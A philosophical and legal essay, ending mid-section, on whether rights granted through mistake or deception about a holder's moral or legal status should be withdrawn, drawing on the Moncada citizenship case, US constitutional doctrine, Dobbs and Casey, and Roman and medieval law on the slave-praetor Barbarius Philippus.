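# Should Rights Granted by Mistake or Deception About Moral Status Be Taken Back?

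## Moral status, legal status and the ways an attribution can be wrong

Legal systems give rights to people, companies and other holders based on beliefs about them, and some of those beliefs turn out to be false. An official may have misread a file, or somebody may have lied. Someone then has to decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the rights. This decision is ethical as well as legal, because it depends partly on what the rights were for and on what their holder would be owed without them.

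Roberto Moncada was born in New York City in July 1950, while his Nicaraguan father worked for his country's mission to the United Nations. The US Constitution makes citizens of people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". This excludes the children of accredited diplomats, who are immune from US jurisdiction. Consuls have immunity only for their official acts, so their children do become citizens. For decades, US officials believed the father was a consul. They issued the son a passport at least five times, and the trial judge in *Roberto Moncada v. Mike Pompeo* noted that more than once they had checked the father's rank and confirmed the son's citizenship. When Moncada applied for a renewal in 2017, they checked again, concluded that the father had been an attaché with full diplomatic immunity, and revoked the passport in 2018.

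In *Moncada v. Rubio* (Johnstone, 2025), a federal appeals court upheld the ruling that Moncada had never been a citizen. The government conceded that it had made the mistakes. The trial judge had found it "impossible to conclude that this is justice". Johnstone, writing for the appeals court, shared the concern but held that courts have no power to correct the government's errors by granting citizenship.

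Moncada is the status-holder here, the being to whom the law granted the disputed rights. The mistaken premise, the false belief on which the grant was based, is that his father was a consul. Whether discovering the mistake gives anyone a good reason to take the rights back may depend on the kind of status involved and the kind of mistake made about it.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if the way others treat it matters morally for its own sake. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) give the example of a vandal who destroys a beautiful painting. The vandal may wrong the people who have a claim on the painting, but does not wrong the painting itself. They define a being as having moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. If dogs have moral status, the reason not to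 kick a dog is what the kick does to the dog. Otherwise, the only reasons concern people, such as the dog's owner.

Many philosophers also speak of full moral status, the kind that nearly everyone attributes to ordinary adult humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the core of full moral status as a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. One may not kill it even to save several others like it. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly.

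Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. DeGrazia and Millum say it is sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. They argue that only a creature with a point of view has interests, and that nobody has given a good reason for ignoring those interests. If sentience were enough for full moral status, most animals would have the same status as most humans, a conclusion that some philosophers welcome but most people reject. DeGrazia and Millum avoid it by reserving moral rights, which block the sacrifice of one individual for the greater good, mainly for beings with some awareness of themselves over time.

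Kant and his successors base moral status on rational agency, the capacity to set ends for oneself by reasoning about what to do. This explains the status of adults well but that of infants poorly, since newborns lack this capacity. Basing moral status on membership in the human species would include infants, but it is hard to see why ancestry should matter so much morally. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, cite the philosopher Jeff McMahan's example of a "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child. It seems to deserve what the child deserves, even though it is still a chimpanzee. Other accounts base moral status on relationships, such as being somebody's child.

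According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no existing theory fully supports the common view that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status while most animals do not. This affects what can count as a mistake, because people who disagree about the grounds of moral status will disagree about whether there was an error. If someone found that a protected creature feels pain but cannot reason, a Kantian would say the finding removes the basis of its moral status, while DeGrazia and Millum would say its status is unchanged.

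Moral status may also come in degrees. A lower degree could mean that the same reasons apply with less force, so that killing a dog takes less justification than killing a person, or that fewer reasons apply, so that one must not hurt a chicken but may kill it. On a threshold view, every being with the relevant capacity has the same status, however well it exercises that capacity, while on a scalar view, more of the capacity brings more status. A small factual error about a being's capacity can therefore be a large moral error on a threshold view, if the being falls just below the threshold, but only a slight one on a scalar view.

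### Legal status

Legal status is the standing a legal system gives a being, such as citizen, adopted child or legal person, and the rights attached to it. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki divides legal persons into two classical categories, human beings and artificial persons such as corporations, and discusses three emerging ones: animals, natural objects and AI systems. Lawmakers can create a legal status by passing a statute, but they cannot make a creature sentient that way.

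So something can have legal status without moral status, or the reverse. A corporation is a legal person, and Kit Yona, a writer for the legal site FindLaw, points out that the law has applied the word "person" even to estates. But a corporation has no experiences. A fine may hurt its shareholders and employees, and on an account like DeGrazia and Millum's, it can wrong only them, not the corporation.

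Elephants are in the opposite position. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), an animal rights group sought a writ of habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners challenge their detention, for five elephants held in a zoo in Colorado Springs. The Colorado Supreme Court refused to grant it. In the passage that CBN quoted, the judges said that the decision "does not turn on our regard for these majestic animals" and that an elephant has no standing to bring such a claim because it is not a person. One can accept the ruling and still think that mistreating an elephant is wrong for the elephant's sake.

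### Sorting the mistakes

The error may concern a fact, a moral principle or a legal classification. When researchers put a noxious chemical on the lips of fish, the fish behave as animals in pain do, and they do so less after a dose of morphine. DeGrazia and Millum count this as evidence of sentience, alongside evidence from anatomy and evolution. A legislature that protected fish because of such experiments would be wrong about a fact if fish feel nothing. It would be wrong about a principle if fish do feel pain but pain has no moral weight in such a simple creature, and no further experiment on fish could reveal that mistake. The word "discovery" fits moral errors awkwardly, because people change their minds about whether sentience matters and may later change them back.

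In an error of classification, officials know the facts about a person but misjudge whether the rule covers them. Nationality law has many examples. *How to deal with quasi-loss of nationality situations* (De Groot and Wautelet, 2014) uses the term "quasi-loss" for cases in which people learn that they never had a nationality that they, and usually the state as well, believed they had. It lists three main causes: a family tie falls away, as when a man turns out not to be a child's legal father; someone misapplied the nationality rules; or the person used a false identity.

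The list is useful, but it mixes what the error was about with how it arose, and these are better kept apart. Disproved paternity is often an error of fact, while identity fraud is a way of producing an error. Moncada's case involved an unusual factual error. It concerned his father's rank, which mattered only because the law attached immunity to it, and the 2018 finding revealed nothing new about Moncada himself.

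Errors in granting a status differ mainly in whether they were honest or resulted from deceit. The officials in Moncada's case made an honest mistake, whereas an applicant who obtains citizenship under an invented name deceives the state. In some European Union countries, de Groot and Wautelet report, the authorities may conclude that this applicant never became a citizen, because the naturalization decree does not contain the applicant's real identity. The person who lies may also be someone other than the status-holder, as when a parent lies on behalf of a child who knows nothing about it. In their analysis of the grounds on which states take citizenship away, Bauböck and Paskalev (2016) list "flawed acquisition" separately from threats to public security and failure to perform a citizen's duties. This makes sense because a flaw in how someone became a citizen is a different kind of reason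 from anything the person did as a citizen afterwards.

Mistakes also differ in size, since a grant may credit a being with status it lacks entirely or with more than it has. Panichas (1997), in *The Rights-Ascription Problem*, separates whether a being qualifies for fundamental rights at all from which particular rights it holds. He argues that even if a fetus qualified for a right to life, it would not follow that it had a right to free expression. Similarly, he notes, a party can have legal standing to sue without having the particular right it sues over. An error about whether a being qualifies at all undermines every fundamental right credited to it, but the other rights can stand if the error concerns only a particular one.

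An animal might receive rights because people think it is aware of itself over time, when it is merely sentient. On DeGrazia and Millum's theory, such an animal has no moral rights, but its pain still counts as much as anyone else's comparable pain, so whoever withdraws the mistakenly granted rights must still take that pain into account. A thing with no moral status may have no interests of its own that withdrawal could harm.

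People can also attribute too little moral status to others, and historically this has had terrible results. Clarke and Savulescu describe how defenders of slavery appealed to supposed natural differences between kinds of people. Aristotle held that some humans lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight. Some later apologists relied on the discredited theory that the human races had evolved separately. These false beliefs helped to justify denying legal rights to people whose moral status was equal to anyone's. Correcting such an error means giving people rights they should have had all along, which raises no puzzle of principle today. It is harder to decide whether to take rights away from a holder who was credited with too much moral status.

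### Undercutting and rebutting discoveries

Suppose a child is registered as a citizen because a witness testified that the child was born inside the country. Years later, it emerges that somebody bribed the witness. The testimony is now worthless as evidence, but it may still be true, since people sometimes pay for true testimony. This is an undercutting discovery, which destroys the evidence for a premise but leaves open whether the premise is true. A rebutting discovery shows that the premise is false, as a reliable hospital record of a birth abroad would.

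The distinction comes from John Pollock's work on how people lose the justification for a belief. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath (2021) explains it using someone who believes Q on the basis of P. A rebutter is a reason to believe that Q is false, and an undercutter is a reason to doubt that P, in the circumstances, guarantees Q. Philosophers dispute how far Pollock's account of undercutting extends. McGrath thinks it has trouble with beliefs that do not rest on inference, but he defends it for beliefs that do. An official's conclusion from a file rests on inference, so his defense covers it.

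Both kinds of discovery appear in Moncada's case. Some of the documents in his favor resulted partly from a confusion between two registers of diplomats, each called the "Blue List". His father was not on the list for Nicaragua's embassy in Washington, but he was on the one for its mission to the United Nations in New York, as an attaché. Learning only that officials had consulted the wrong list would have undercut their earlier conclusion without showing what rank his father held. Finding his father's name on the right list was a reason to think the conclusion was false.

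It was still not proof. Johnstone describes a document of May 1949 in which President Truman recognized the father as a consul, and a United Nations document of July 1950 that gave him both titles. The government never produced a certificate from the time showing when the President had received him as a diplomat. The trial judge weighed all this and found the case for immunity clear and convincing. A rebutting discovery is thus one that counts against the premise itself, whether weakly or strongly.

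### What the cases can prove

Most of the legal cases that bear on this subject concern a mistake about the legal status of someone whose moral status was never in doubt, such as Moncada or a child who loses a nationality along with a legal father. If a court lets a wrongly registered citizen keep a passport, its reasons may depend on the fact that the citizen is a person, with plans and attachments that the loss would damage. Those reasons might not apply to a being that turned out to have no moral status. Corporations do not provide the missing evidence, because their legal status does not depend on anyone's believing that they have feelings. The cases are therefore better evidence about how to treat people after an official error than about what, if anything, is owed to a rights holder mistakenly credited with moral status.

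There are four views on what should happen when rights turn out to have been granted on a false premise about moral status. On the first, rights should depend on the facts, so these rights lose their justification once the premise is found to be false. On the second, the status should stay because of finality, the principle that a decision made by the proper procedure should stand even if it proves wrong. On the third, living with a status for years creates new claims, whether or not the premise was ever true. On the fourth, the discovery changes nothing because the rights never depended on the premise.

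## The view that rights should follow the facts

Suppose a legislature gives fish a legal right not to be killed because its members believe fish feel pain, and fishing crews lose their livelihoods. Then, contrary to the evidence DeGrazia and Millum collected, researchers show that fish feel nothing. Many people would think that the crews should be allowed to fish again, and that taking back the right would not wrong the fish.

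The reasoning behind this reaction has six steps:

1. Only a certain feature of the holder justified the right.
2. The holder lacks that feature.
3. So nothing justifies the right.
4. Keeping the right imposes costs on other people.
5. Nobody should have to bear the costs of a right that nothing justifies.
6. So the right should end.

Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, observes that people usually posit rights in order to protect persons and their vital interests. If fish need feeling to have interests, and they feel nothing, then their right protects no interest of theirs, but it still burdens the crews.

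Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, describes how such a right might come about. He imagines a robot that patrols a shopping mall, chats with customers, and begs a bystander for protection when somebody attacks it. Nearly all experts might agree that it is no more conscious than a desktop computer, but if enough people still believed that it suffers, they could press governments to protect such robots. Schwitzgebel also considers later machines that might really be persons. He warns that treating them as persons risks sacrificing human interests "for the sake of entities without interests worth the sacrifice". He is equally concerned about wronging beings who deserve rights, so the argument for taking rights back needs a reliable finding that the holder lacks the feature that would justify them.

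The argument also depends on someone being harmed by the mistake, and it is hard to say whom Roberto Moncada's passport harmed. Letting one man in his late sixties keep the citizenship he had always believed he had would have done other Americans very little harm, so the case for correcting his status has to rest mainly on something else, such as fairness to people in his position who never got a passport.

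### When the reason for a law ceases

The idea behind the argument is an old legal maxim, *cessante ratione legis cessat ipsa lex*, or "when the reason for a law ceases, so does the law itself". In *Perry v. Inhabitants of Town of Lincolnville* (1950), a Maine court took the maxim from the English jurist Edward Coke and dropped an old rule that required taxpayers to carry their tax lists to the assessors in person. The judges thought the rule had once made sense because many places had no mail service, and an assessor with questions would otherwise have had to travel over poor roads to ask them, but that reason no longer applied. In *Flores-Haro v. Slade* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon gave the example of a reduced speed limit near a school that later stops being a school.

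Courts have applied the maxim more narrowly than its wording suggests. American judges apply it most readily to rules made by judges, which they can also overturn. They generally leave the repeal of a statute to the legislature, and traditionally they will not ask whether the legislators had good information, or even whether somebody deceived them. The fish's right would therefore probably stay in force until the legislature acted. *Perry* is also weak evidence that courts will use the maxim to take a benefit away from someone, because dropping the rule in that case relieved taxpayers of a burden.

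The maxim does not quite fit a mistaken premise either, because the school in the example was once a school, whereas the fish never felt anything. A supporter of correction can reply that a law that never had a good reason is in a worse position than one that had a good reason and lost it. That seems right about the future of the law, but it leaves open what should happen to everything people did under it.

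### Laws that depend on a state of facts

American constitutional law has a doctrine that does apply to statutes. The First World War brought a sudden influx of people to Washington, D.C., and in 1919 Congress controlled rents there as an emergency measure. It extended the controls twice, declaring in May 1922 that the emergency still existed. That August, a rent commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, an apartment house. The owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

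Justice Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), agreed that they could make this argument. Judges should respect what a legislature declares about the facts, but they may not ignore "an obvious mistake" if the law is valid only when the declaration is true. A law that depends on an emergency, or on some other state of facts, may cease to operate when the facts change, even if it was valid when passed. Holmes noted that the government now needed far fewer new employees and that recent building might have made homes easier to find. He said that if the only question had been whether the controls were still in force in 1924, the Court would have had to answer no. But the commission's order reached back to March 1922, so the Court sent the case back for a trial judge to determine what conditions in Washington had been like then.

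This comes close to the argument for correction. The tenants had a right to controlled rents because of an emergency, the emergency seemed to have ended, and the landlords were bearing the cost. A California court, in *Birkenfeld v. City of Berkeley*, later read *Chastleton* to mean that the Supreme Court would not tolerate those controls beyond the wartime emergency. However, the landlords could challenge the controls because the controls interfered with their own property rights, which the Fifth Amendment protects. Someone who merely dislikes a law does not gain a case against it just because its original reason is gone. The disputed fact also concerned the city, and nobody had discovered anything about the tenants.

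Justice Stone came closer to the case of an individual holder when he wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). A federal law of 1923 banned the shipment between states of "filled milk", in which another fat replaces the milk fat. Prosecutors had charged a company with shipping Milnut, a mix of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. Stone repeated that people can challenge a statute by showing that the facts it presupposes no longer exist. He added that someone can also accept the statute in general but show that a particular article differs so much from the rest of its class that the reason for the rule does not apply to it. By analogy, a law protecting sentient animals may be good and still have no reason to cover a species that turns out to feel nothing. But Stone allowed that the difficulty of administering an exception can count against making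 one. For example, a legislature might sensibly protect all fish to avoid testing each species.

The company still lost. Stone held that courts reviewing a law of this kind may ask only whether any state of facts, known or reasonably assumed, supports it. Congressional committees had heard from scientists and concluded that filled milk lacked the vitamins in butterfat and that buyers often mistook it for real milk. The matter was at least debatable, so it was for Congress to settle. When the federal law came before the U.S. Supreme Court again, the Court noted that state laws against filled milk had met with "varying results" in court. Courts therefore recognize the argument that a law should end because its factual basis is false, but it is usually difficult to win with.

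### Overruling a right

Legislators can repeal a right they created by statute. A right that a court has found in the Constitution usually lasts until the court overrules its own decision. Under *stare decisis*, the practice of following earlier decisions, judges want a reason to overrule beyond the belief that the earlier decision was wrong.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992) has the best-known list of what courts might want, beyond the belief that a precedent was wrong, before overturning it. The Court was deciding whether to keep the right to abortion that it had recognized in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter asked whether the rule had proved unworkable, whether people had relied on it, and whether later legal developments had made it obsolete. They also asked whether the facts had changed so much, "or come to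 be seen so differently", that the rule had lost its justification. This wording covers new discoveries about facts that were always true, as well as changes in the facts themselves.

One of the two examples the justices gave in *Casey* was a 1923 decision in which the Court struck down a minimum wage for women because it violated freedom of contract. They wrote that the decision assumed a mostly unregulated market could meet basic human needs. The Depression convinced most people that it could not, and in 1937 the Court reversed itself. Employers lost a constitutional right because its factual premise had proved false, so this is the closest of these cases to the correction view in practice.

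The other example was racial segregation. The Court had upheld it in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, on the ground that separation marked Black people as inferior only if they chose to see it that way. By 1954, when the Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, this was plainly false. The justices in *Casey* thought *Plessy* had been wrong from the start, but added that its factual mistake alone was enough to require the Court to reexamine it. *Brown* gave people rights they should already have had, so it does not directly support taking rights away.

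Some of the facts in *Roe* were also out of date. In 1973 a fetus usually became viable, meaning able to survive outside the womb, at about 28 weeks, and by 1992 this sometimes happened at 23 or 24. The justices decided that the change did not matter, because *Roe* had let states ban most abortions from viability onward, and the week of viability affected only when a ban could begin. Anyone who argues for correcting a right likewise has to check whether the mistaken fact was part of the reason for granting it. If scientists found that fish feel pain through a different part of the brain than the legislators had supposed, the reason for the right would be unchanged.

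In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). The majority argued that *Roe* had misread the Constitution, so the alleged error was about law. Nobody had discovered that women lacked a feature on which the right depended. The justices disagreed over whether such an error was enough to justify overruling a decision, and over whether reliance, meaning the choices people make expecting a right to continue, could protect the right anyway.

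The *Dobbs* majority held that judges may overrule an "egregiously wrong" decision without waiting for new facts. It asked whether overruling *Plessy* had been unjustified until the country had lived through half a century of segregation. It also pointed out that the Court had once overruled a decision after only three years, without citing new facts. That decision had allowed schools to make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag. The majority gave weight to the concrete reliance that people place in contracts and property. It reasoned that abortion is generally a response to something unplanned, so people could adjust their plans almost at once. The justices in *Casey* had described a broader reliance, in which people formed relationships and women built working lives on the assumption that abortion would be available if contraception failed. The *Dobbs* majority answered that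 judges are poorly equipped to measure such effects.

Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented. They accepted that the Court might overrule a decision just because it was terribly wrong, but they noted that the Court had overruled the flag-salute decision before anyone had relied on it much, and that doing so protected individual rights. People had relied on *Roe* for half a century. About 45 percent of pregnancies in the United States are unplanned, the dissenters wrote, and women had made decisions about education, work and where to live knowing that they could end one. If only economic reliance counted, they added, the Court could let the states decide whom people may marry without considering anyone's settled expectations.

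The majority seems right that an error does not become correct by lasting a long time. People arranged their lives around segregation too, and few would now call that a good reason to have kept it. The dissenters seem right that an effect can be large even if a court cannot measure it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should weigh such effects. The majority left that to legislatures and observed that women were 55.5 percent of voters in the 2020 election in Mississippi, whose law was at issue. That answer would be less reassuring to a rights holder who cannot vote, such as a child or an animal.

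The dispute also shows that the argument for correction is incomplete. It includes the burden a right places on other people but leaves out the harm that removing the right would do to its holder. Losing a right may not harm fish that feel nothing, but it usually harms a person.

### People who never benefited from the error

Imagine another boy born in New York in July 1950, whose father had the same diplomatic rank as Moncada's. Officials read this father's file correctly, so the boy never got an American passport. If Moncada had kept his passport, the two men would have had different rights only because an official made a mistake about Moncada.

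Schwitzgebel states a principle that makes it look unfair to let someone keep a right granted by mistake or deception. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain why. He and Mara Garza use the principle to argue that a machine resembling humans in every relevant respect would deserve the same consideration. But the principle can also count against someone who already holds a right, because an official's error in that person's favor does not look like a relevant difference between them and everyone else in the same position. The unfairness is easier to resent when the holder lied, but it exists even when everyone was honest.

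The government could instead end the unfairness by making the second man a citizen too. Revoking Moncada's passport does not help that man, and philosophers who raise the "leveling-down objection" doubt that equality is at all good when it makes one person worse off and nobody better off. The objection is weaker when the right holder's gain is somebody else's loss. If a tribe divides a fixed sum among its members, each person enrolled by mistake reduces everyone else's share, and correcting the roll gives the others money they were owed.

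Courts do not always require this kind of consistency. The company in *Carolene Products* objected that Congress had banned filled milk but not butter substitutes made with vegetable fat. Justice Stone replied that a legislature may attack one abuse and leave another alone. He was writing about ordinary commerce, and he suggested in a footnote that judges might need to look harder at laws directed at religious, national or racial minorities. Still, a state that lets one mistaken grant stand while refusing similar applicants is not obviously breaking the law. It would owe those applicants an explanation, which might include the years the holder has already lived with the status.

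### Whether the original reason was the only one

The argument's first step, that the right was justified only by a feature its holders were wrongly believed to have, is the least secure. People's reason for granting a right is separate from what can justify it now, though the two are easily confused because legislators often record a reason when they grant a right. Discovering that the holders lack the feature may undermine that original reason without affecting the right's present justification.

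Congress banned filled milk for two reasons, poor nutrition and fraud. Restoring the missing vitamins would have removed the first reason, but buyers would still have had trouble telling the product from real milk. Under Stone's test, even a reason Congress had never mentioned would have been enough to uphold the ban. The majority in *Dobbs* applied a similarly lenient test to Mississippi's abortion law and listed several interests that could support such a law, including protecting fetal life and the mother's health.

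In *Chastleton*, Holmes also considered whether the cost of living in Washington, which was still high, could justify the rent controls without the wartime emergency. He said that it could not. So even in the case that best supports correction, the judge did not assume that the controls were unjustified just because the original reason for them was gone.

The justices in *Casey* made this point about a right, writing that even if *Roe* had given too little weight to the state's interest in the fetus, that error would not affect the Constitution's recognition of the woman's liberty. One could also see *Roe* as a case about bodily integrity, like the cases that limit the government's power to force medical treatment on people. The *Dobbs* majority later found no constitutional basis for the right, however, and a second ground for a right is not necessarily a good one.

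A defender of correction can repair the argument by replacing its first step with the claim that no reason, old or new, now justifies the right. The conclusion still follows, but discovering the mistake or deception is no longer enough to prove it, because someone must also look for other reasons and find none good enough. The defender can fairly ask whoever wants to keep the right to do most of the searching. The reasons offered must be good ones, since with enough ingenuity one can think of some reason for almost any right. Judges accept almost any conceivable reason for a commercial regulation out of respect for elected legislatures, but a person deciding what would be right has no cause to be so lenient.

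The new reason must also support the same right. Suppose fish feel nothing, but their numbers are collapsing. This could justify limiting the catch for the sake of people who will want to fish later. It would not give each fish a right to its life, and the crews could go back to work within the limit.

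## The view that a status once granted should stand

Defenders of correction ask whether anything now justifies a right. Defenders of finality think this is usually the wrong question when someone already holds a status through a decision made in the regular way. On their view, Roberto Moncada should have remained a citizen because officials had repeatedly confirmed that he was one. Their argument doesn't depend on the nearly seventy years he lived as an American, though those years matter to people who think claims grow with time.

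Courts already treat most of their own decisions as final once the time to appeal has passed, mainly because disputes have to end at some point. But convenience would be a poor reason to leave a person with the wrong nationality or the wrong parents, so finality about status also needs a moral defense. A common one is that people can plan their lives only if the law is reasonably stable.

### Stable rules and stable decisions

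Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), told the story of Rex, a king who tries to give his subjects laws and fails in eight ways. Two of these are changing the rules so often that nobody can act on them and passing laws that change the legal effect of past actions. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of the eight ways had made no law at all. Joseph Raz, in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), argued that law has to be able to guide people's behavior, and that it must be fairly stable to do so. Someone starting a business that will take years to pay off needs some idea of what the tax laws will be by then.

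Both philosophers were writing mainly about general rules, and revoking Moncada's passport changed no rule. The rule on diplomats' children was the same in 2018 as in 1950. One of Fuller's eight requirements, that officials apply the rules as announced, even counts against Moncada, because the officials who issued his passports had not done so.

A defender of finality therefore has to add that people also plan around official decisions about themselves, which they often have no way to check. Moncada could read the Constitution, but whether it made him a citizen depended on diplomatic records that even officials had misread. If officials may reclassify people whenever they reread a file, those people are in much the same position as Rex's subjects, even if no statute changes. This seems right, at least for a status like citizenship, which affects where a person may live and work.

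Fuller gave an example that supports the extra step. He imagined a statute that makes a marriage valid only if the person performing the ceremony puts a special stamp on the certificate. The state's printing press breaks down, no stamps arrive, and many couples who have never heard of the requirement marry without them. Fuller generally opposed retroactive laws, but he thought the legislature would serve the rule of law by passing one to make these marriages valid. Applying the original statute strictly would upset the plans of people who reasonably believed they were married.

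Stability is only one consideration among several. Raz stressed that a legal system can respect the rule of law and be deeply unjust, and that the rule of law sometimes has to give way to other aims. Stability is also a stronger objection to repeated or unannounced changes than to a single correction with fair warning. If a legislature learned that fish feel nothing and repealed their right to life, once and with notice, it would do nothing that Fuller or Raz objected to. Finality is much more plausible for decisions about particular rights holders than for general laws.

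### The runaway slave who became praetor

Roman jurists considered what to do about an official decision based on a false belief about a person's status. Barbarius Philippus, a runaway slave, hid his condition, stood for office in Rome and became a praetor, a magistrate who administered justice, although Roman custom barred slaves from public office. The jurist Ulpian discussed the case in the early third century, and the emperor Justinian's compilers later included the passage in the Digest (1.14.3), their collection of extracts from the jurists.

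Ulpian asked whether everything Barbarius had ordered and decreed was void, or valid for the sake of the people who had brought cases before him. He answered that all of it should stand, for two reasons. The first was humanity. In Scott's (1932) translation, in *The Digest or Pandects*, Ulpian calls this "the more humane view to take". If the decrees were void, a creditor who had won a judgment in Barbarius's court would lose it through no fault of his own, since he had no reason to suspect the judge. This reason concerns the litigants, so it would hold even if the magistrate had no interests.

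Ulpian's second reason was that the Roman people had the power to give a slave this office, and would have freed Barbarius if they had known he was a slave. He added that the same was true, even more so, of the emperor. This reason is weaker because it depends on a guess about what voters would have done. The historian Cassius Dio described another slave who served as praetor, in the first century BCE. When the Romans discovered that he was a slave, they threw him from the Tarpeian Rock.

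Ulpian upheld the decisions Barbarius made as praetor, but it is much less clear that he upheld Barbarius's own status. Elsewhere in the Digest, he told provincial governors to follow the facts proved before them because, in Scott's translation, "The truth is not changed by error". The two passages are consistent if the judgments stood and Barbarius was still a slave.

### Whether common error makes law

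Medieval jurists argued about this point for centuries. It mattered in practice because Italian cities had growing numbers of elected officials, and people sometimes discovered that an appointment was invalid only after the official had been deciding cases for years. Rossi (2019) follows the debate from the thirteenth century onward in *Representation and Ostensible Authority in Medieval Learned Law*.

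Accursius, who completed the standard commentary on Roman law around 1230, divided the passage into three questions: whether Barbarius was really praetor, whether his acts were valid, and whether he became free. He found a clear answer only to the second. But he assumed that an official's acts were valid only if the appointment was, so he defended the appointment too, reading the passage to mean that the error gave Barbarius a real status.

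Later jurists separated the two. Pope Innocent IV, also a leading canon lawyer, held that a secretly heretical bishop's official acts belong to the office and not to him. They could therefore be valid despite his heresy, provided a superior had confirmed him in office. In the fourteenth century, Baldus de Ubaldis adapted this idea to Barbarius, whose appointment had been defective from the start. As Rossi reconstructs it, Baldus held that Barbarius had no valid claim to represent the office, but that what he did in its name still bound outsiders. By 1485, when Jason de Mayno lectured on the passage at Pavia, the common opinion was that Barbarius had been neither free nor a true praetor.

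So the winning interpretation gives less support to letting a status stand than the story suggests. It protects people who relied on the holder but not the holder. Under this interpretation, a judge who turned out to be ineligible for lack of citizenship would be removed, but their judgments would all remain in force.

The maxim *communis error facit ius*, "common error makes law", came from this debate. Most jurists did not take it literally and usually also required a "colored title", meaning an appointment that looked regular and came from someone with the power to make it. Paulus de Castro, a fifteenth-century jurist, held that if a real notary had secretly lost his office, the documents he went on drafting were valid. If a man had never been appointed, his documents were worthless, however many people took him for a notary, because the error had to begin with something an authority had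 done.

Some jurists rejected the maxim outright. Hugo Donellus, in the sixteenth century, thought it absurd that law, which is supposed to be fair and good, could arise from mistakes. He agreed that Barbarius's acts were valid, but attributed their validity to the public benefit. Arnoldus Vinnius, in the seventeenth, discussed a will witnessed by a slave whom everyone believed to be free. He found it ridiculous to conclude from the will's validity that error makes law, since the emperor had upheld the will out of generosity toward the person who made it. They seem right, because an error explains why people relied on something but not why their reliance deserves protection.

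The maxim eventually protected status in a French case of 1883. The mayor of Montrouge, near Paris, had ignored a rule about the order in which he could delegate town councilors to perform civil marriages, which in principle made the marriages void. The court upheld them. It reasoned that although the mayor may have been mistaken about the law, the couples had been mistaken about a fact, namely whether the man marrying them had the power to do so. The case is close to Fuller's example of the missing stamps, and it suggests that the maxim is most useful to a status-holder when, as here, the person was entitled to the status and the defect was entirely the official's. Moncada, by contrast, was not entitled to a passport, although the officials had full power to issue passports.

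American judges have applied a similar doctrine to "de facto officers", people who hold office under a defective appointment, justifying it as necessary to protect the public. But in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court refused to uphold the decision of an improperly appointed panel of judges, because Ryder had objected to the panel at once. Rossi points out that the case involved no common mistake to protect. A timely objection therefore defeats the argument from reliance, at least for the person who made it.

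### Grants of freedom that nobody could reopen

Other Roman rules protected the holder's own status more directly. A master under twenty could free a slave only if he proved a good reason to a council, such as that the slave was his natural brother or sister, or had been his nurse. According to Justinian's Institutes (1.6.6), the official textbook of Roman law, once the council had approved a reason, true or false, nobody could reopen the decision. If a young man convinced the council that a slave was his half-brother, the slave stayed free even if they later turned out to be unrelated.

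This is the Roman text closest to the problem of mistaken status, because the false belief was about the person who gained the right. The jurist Marcian reported, at Digest 40.2.9, that the emperor Antoninus Pius had taken the same position. Anyone who doubted the reason for freeing a slave had to object before the council approved it. Antoninus Pius added that nobody could use the rule to free someone else's slave, so the loss from a young master's mistake or lie fell on him and not on a stranger.

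In the Roman Empire, a person who merely passed as free did not have a final status until officials had ruled on it. Evans Grubbs (2013), in *Between Slavery and Freedom*, describes lawsuits in which someone could claim that a person living as free was really a slave. The claimant had to prove it, which gave the person some protection but not immunity. The emperor Diocletian told the governor of Syria that officials deciding whether someone was freeborn should question slaves under torture, so that outsiders of low descent could not slip in among the freeborn.

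Under title 40.15 of the Digest, nobody could challenge the free status of a person who had been dead for more than five years. The emperor Nerva introduced this rule at the end of the first century. Hadrian extended it by forbidding challenges to living people if success would cast doubt on the status of someone who had died more than five years earlier. The children of a slave woman were slaves, but once a mother had died as a free woman and five years had passed, nobody could enslave her children by proving that she had been a slave.

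The bar blocked only challenges to a person's freedom. The jurist Hermogenian wrote that after the five years one could still prove that a person who had died in slavery had really been free. Evans Grubbs explains that illegal enslavement did not change the status of a freeborn person, who could recover freedom by proving the facts. Relatives could bring the case against the enslaved person's wishes, because having a kinsman in slavery was an insult to the family. The Romans thus tended to correct mistakes that had taken away someone's freedom but not those that had granted it.

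Roman law made an exception for fraud. Some masters let their slaves claim in court to be freeborn, then deliberately lost the case. Title 40.16 of the Digest deals with this collusion. Under Domitian, the Senate decreed that whoever exposed it would receive the slave as a reward. Marcus Aurelius later allowed people to expose it only within five years of the judgment, so even a fraudulent judgment eventually became final.

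These rules look attractive today partly because nobody should have been a slave. Any rule that kept a person free reached the right result, whatever the council had believed about half-brothers and nurses, and that part of the appeal has nothing to do with finality. The Roman texts show that a legal system can work while refusing to reopen mistaken grants of status, but they are weaker evidence that it should refuse when the original rule was fair.

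### Adoption in English law

Courts recently faced this question in English adoption law, under rules that most people would regard as fair. An adoption order ends the legal tie between a child and the birth parents and makes the child legally the adopters' own. On April 22, 2026, after reviewing the earlier cases, a unanimous UK Supreme Court held in *X and Y (Children)* (Stephens and Simler, 2026) that courts have no general power to revoke a valid order.

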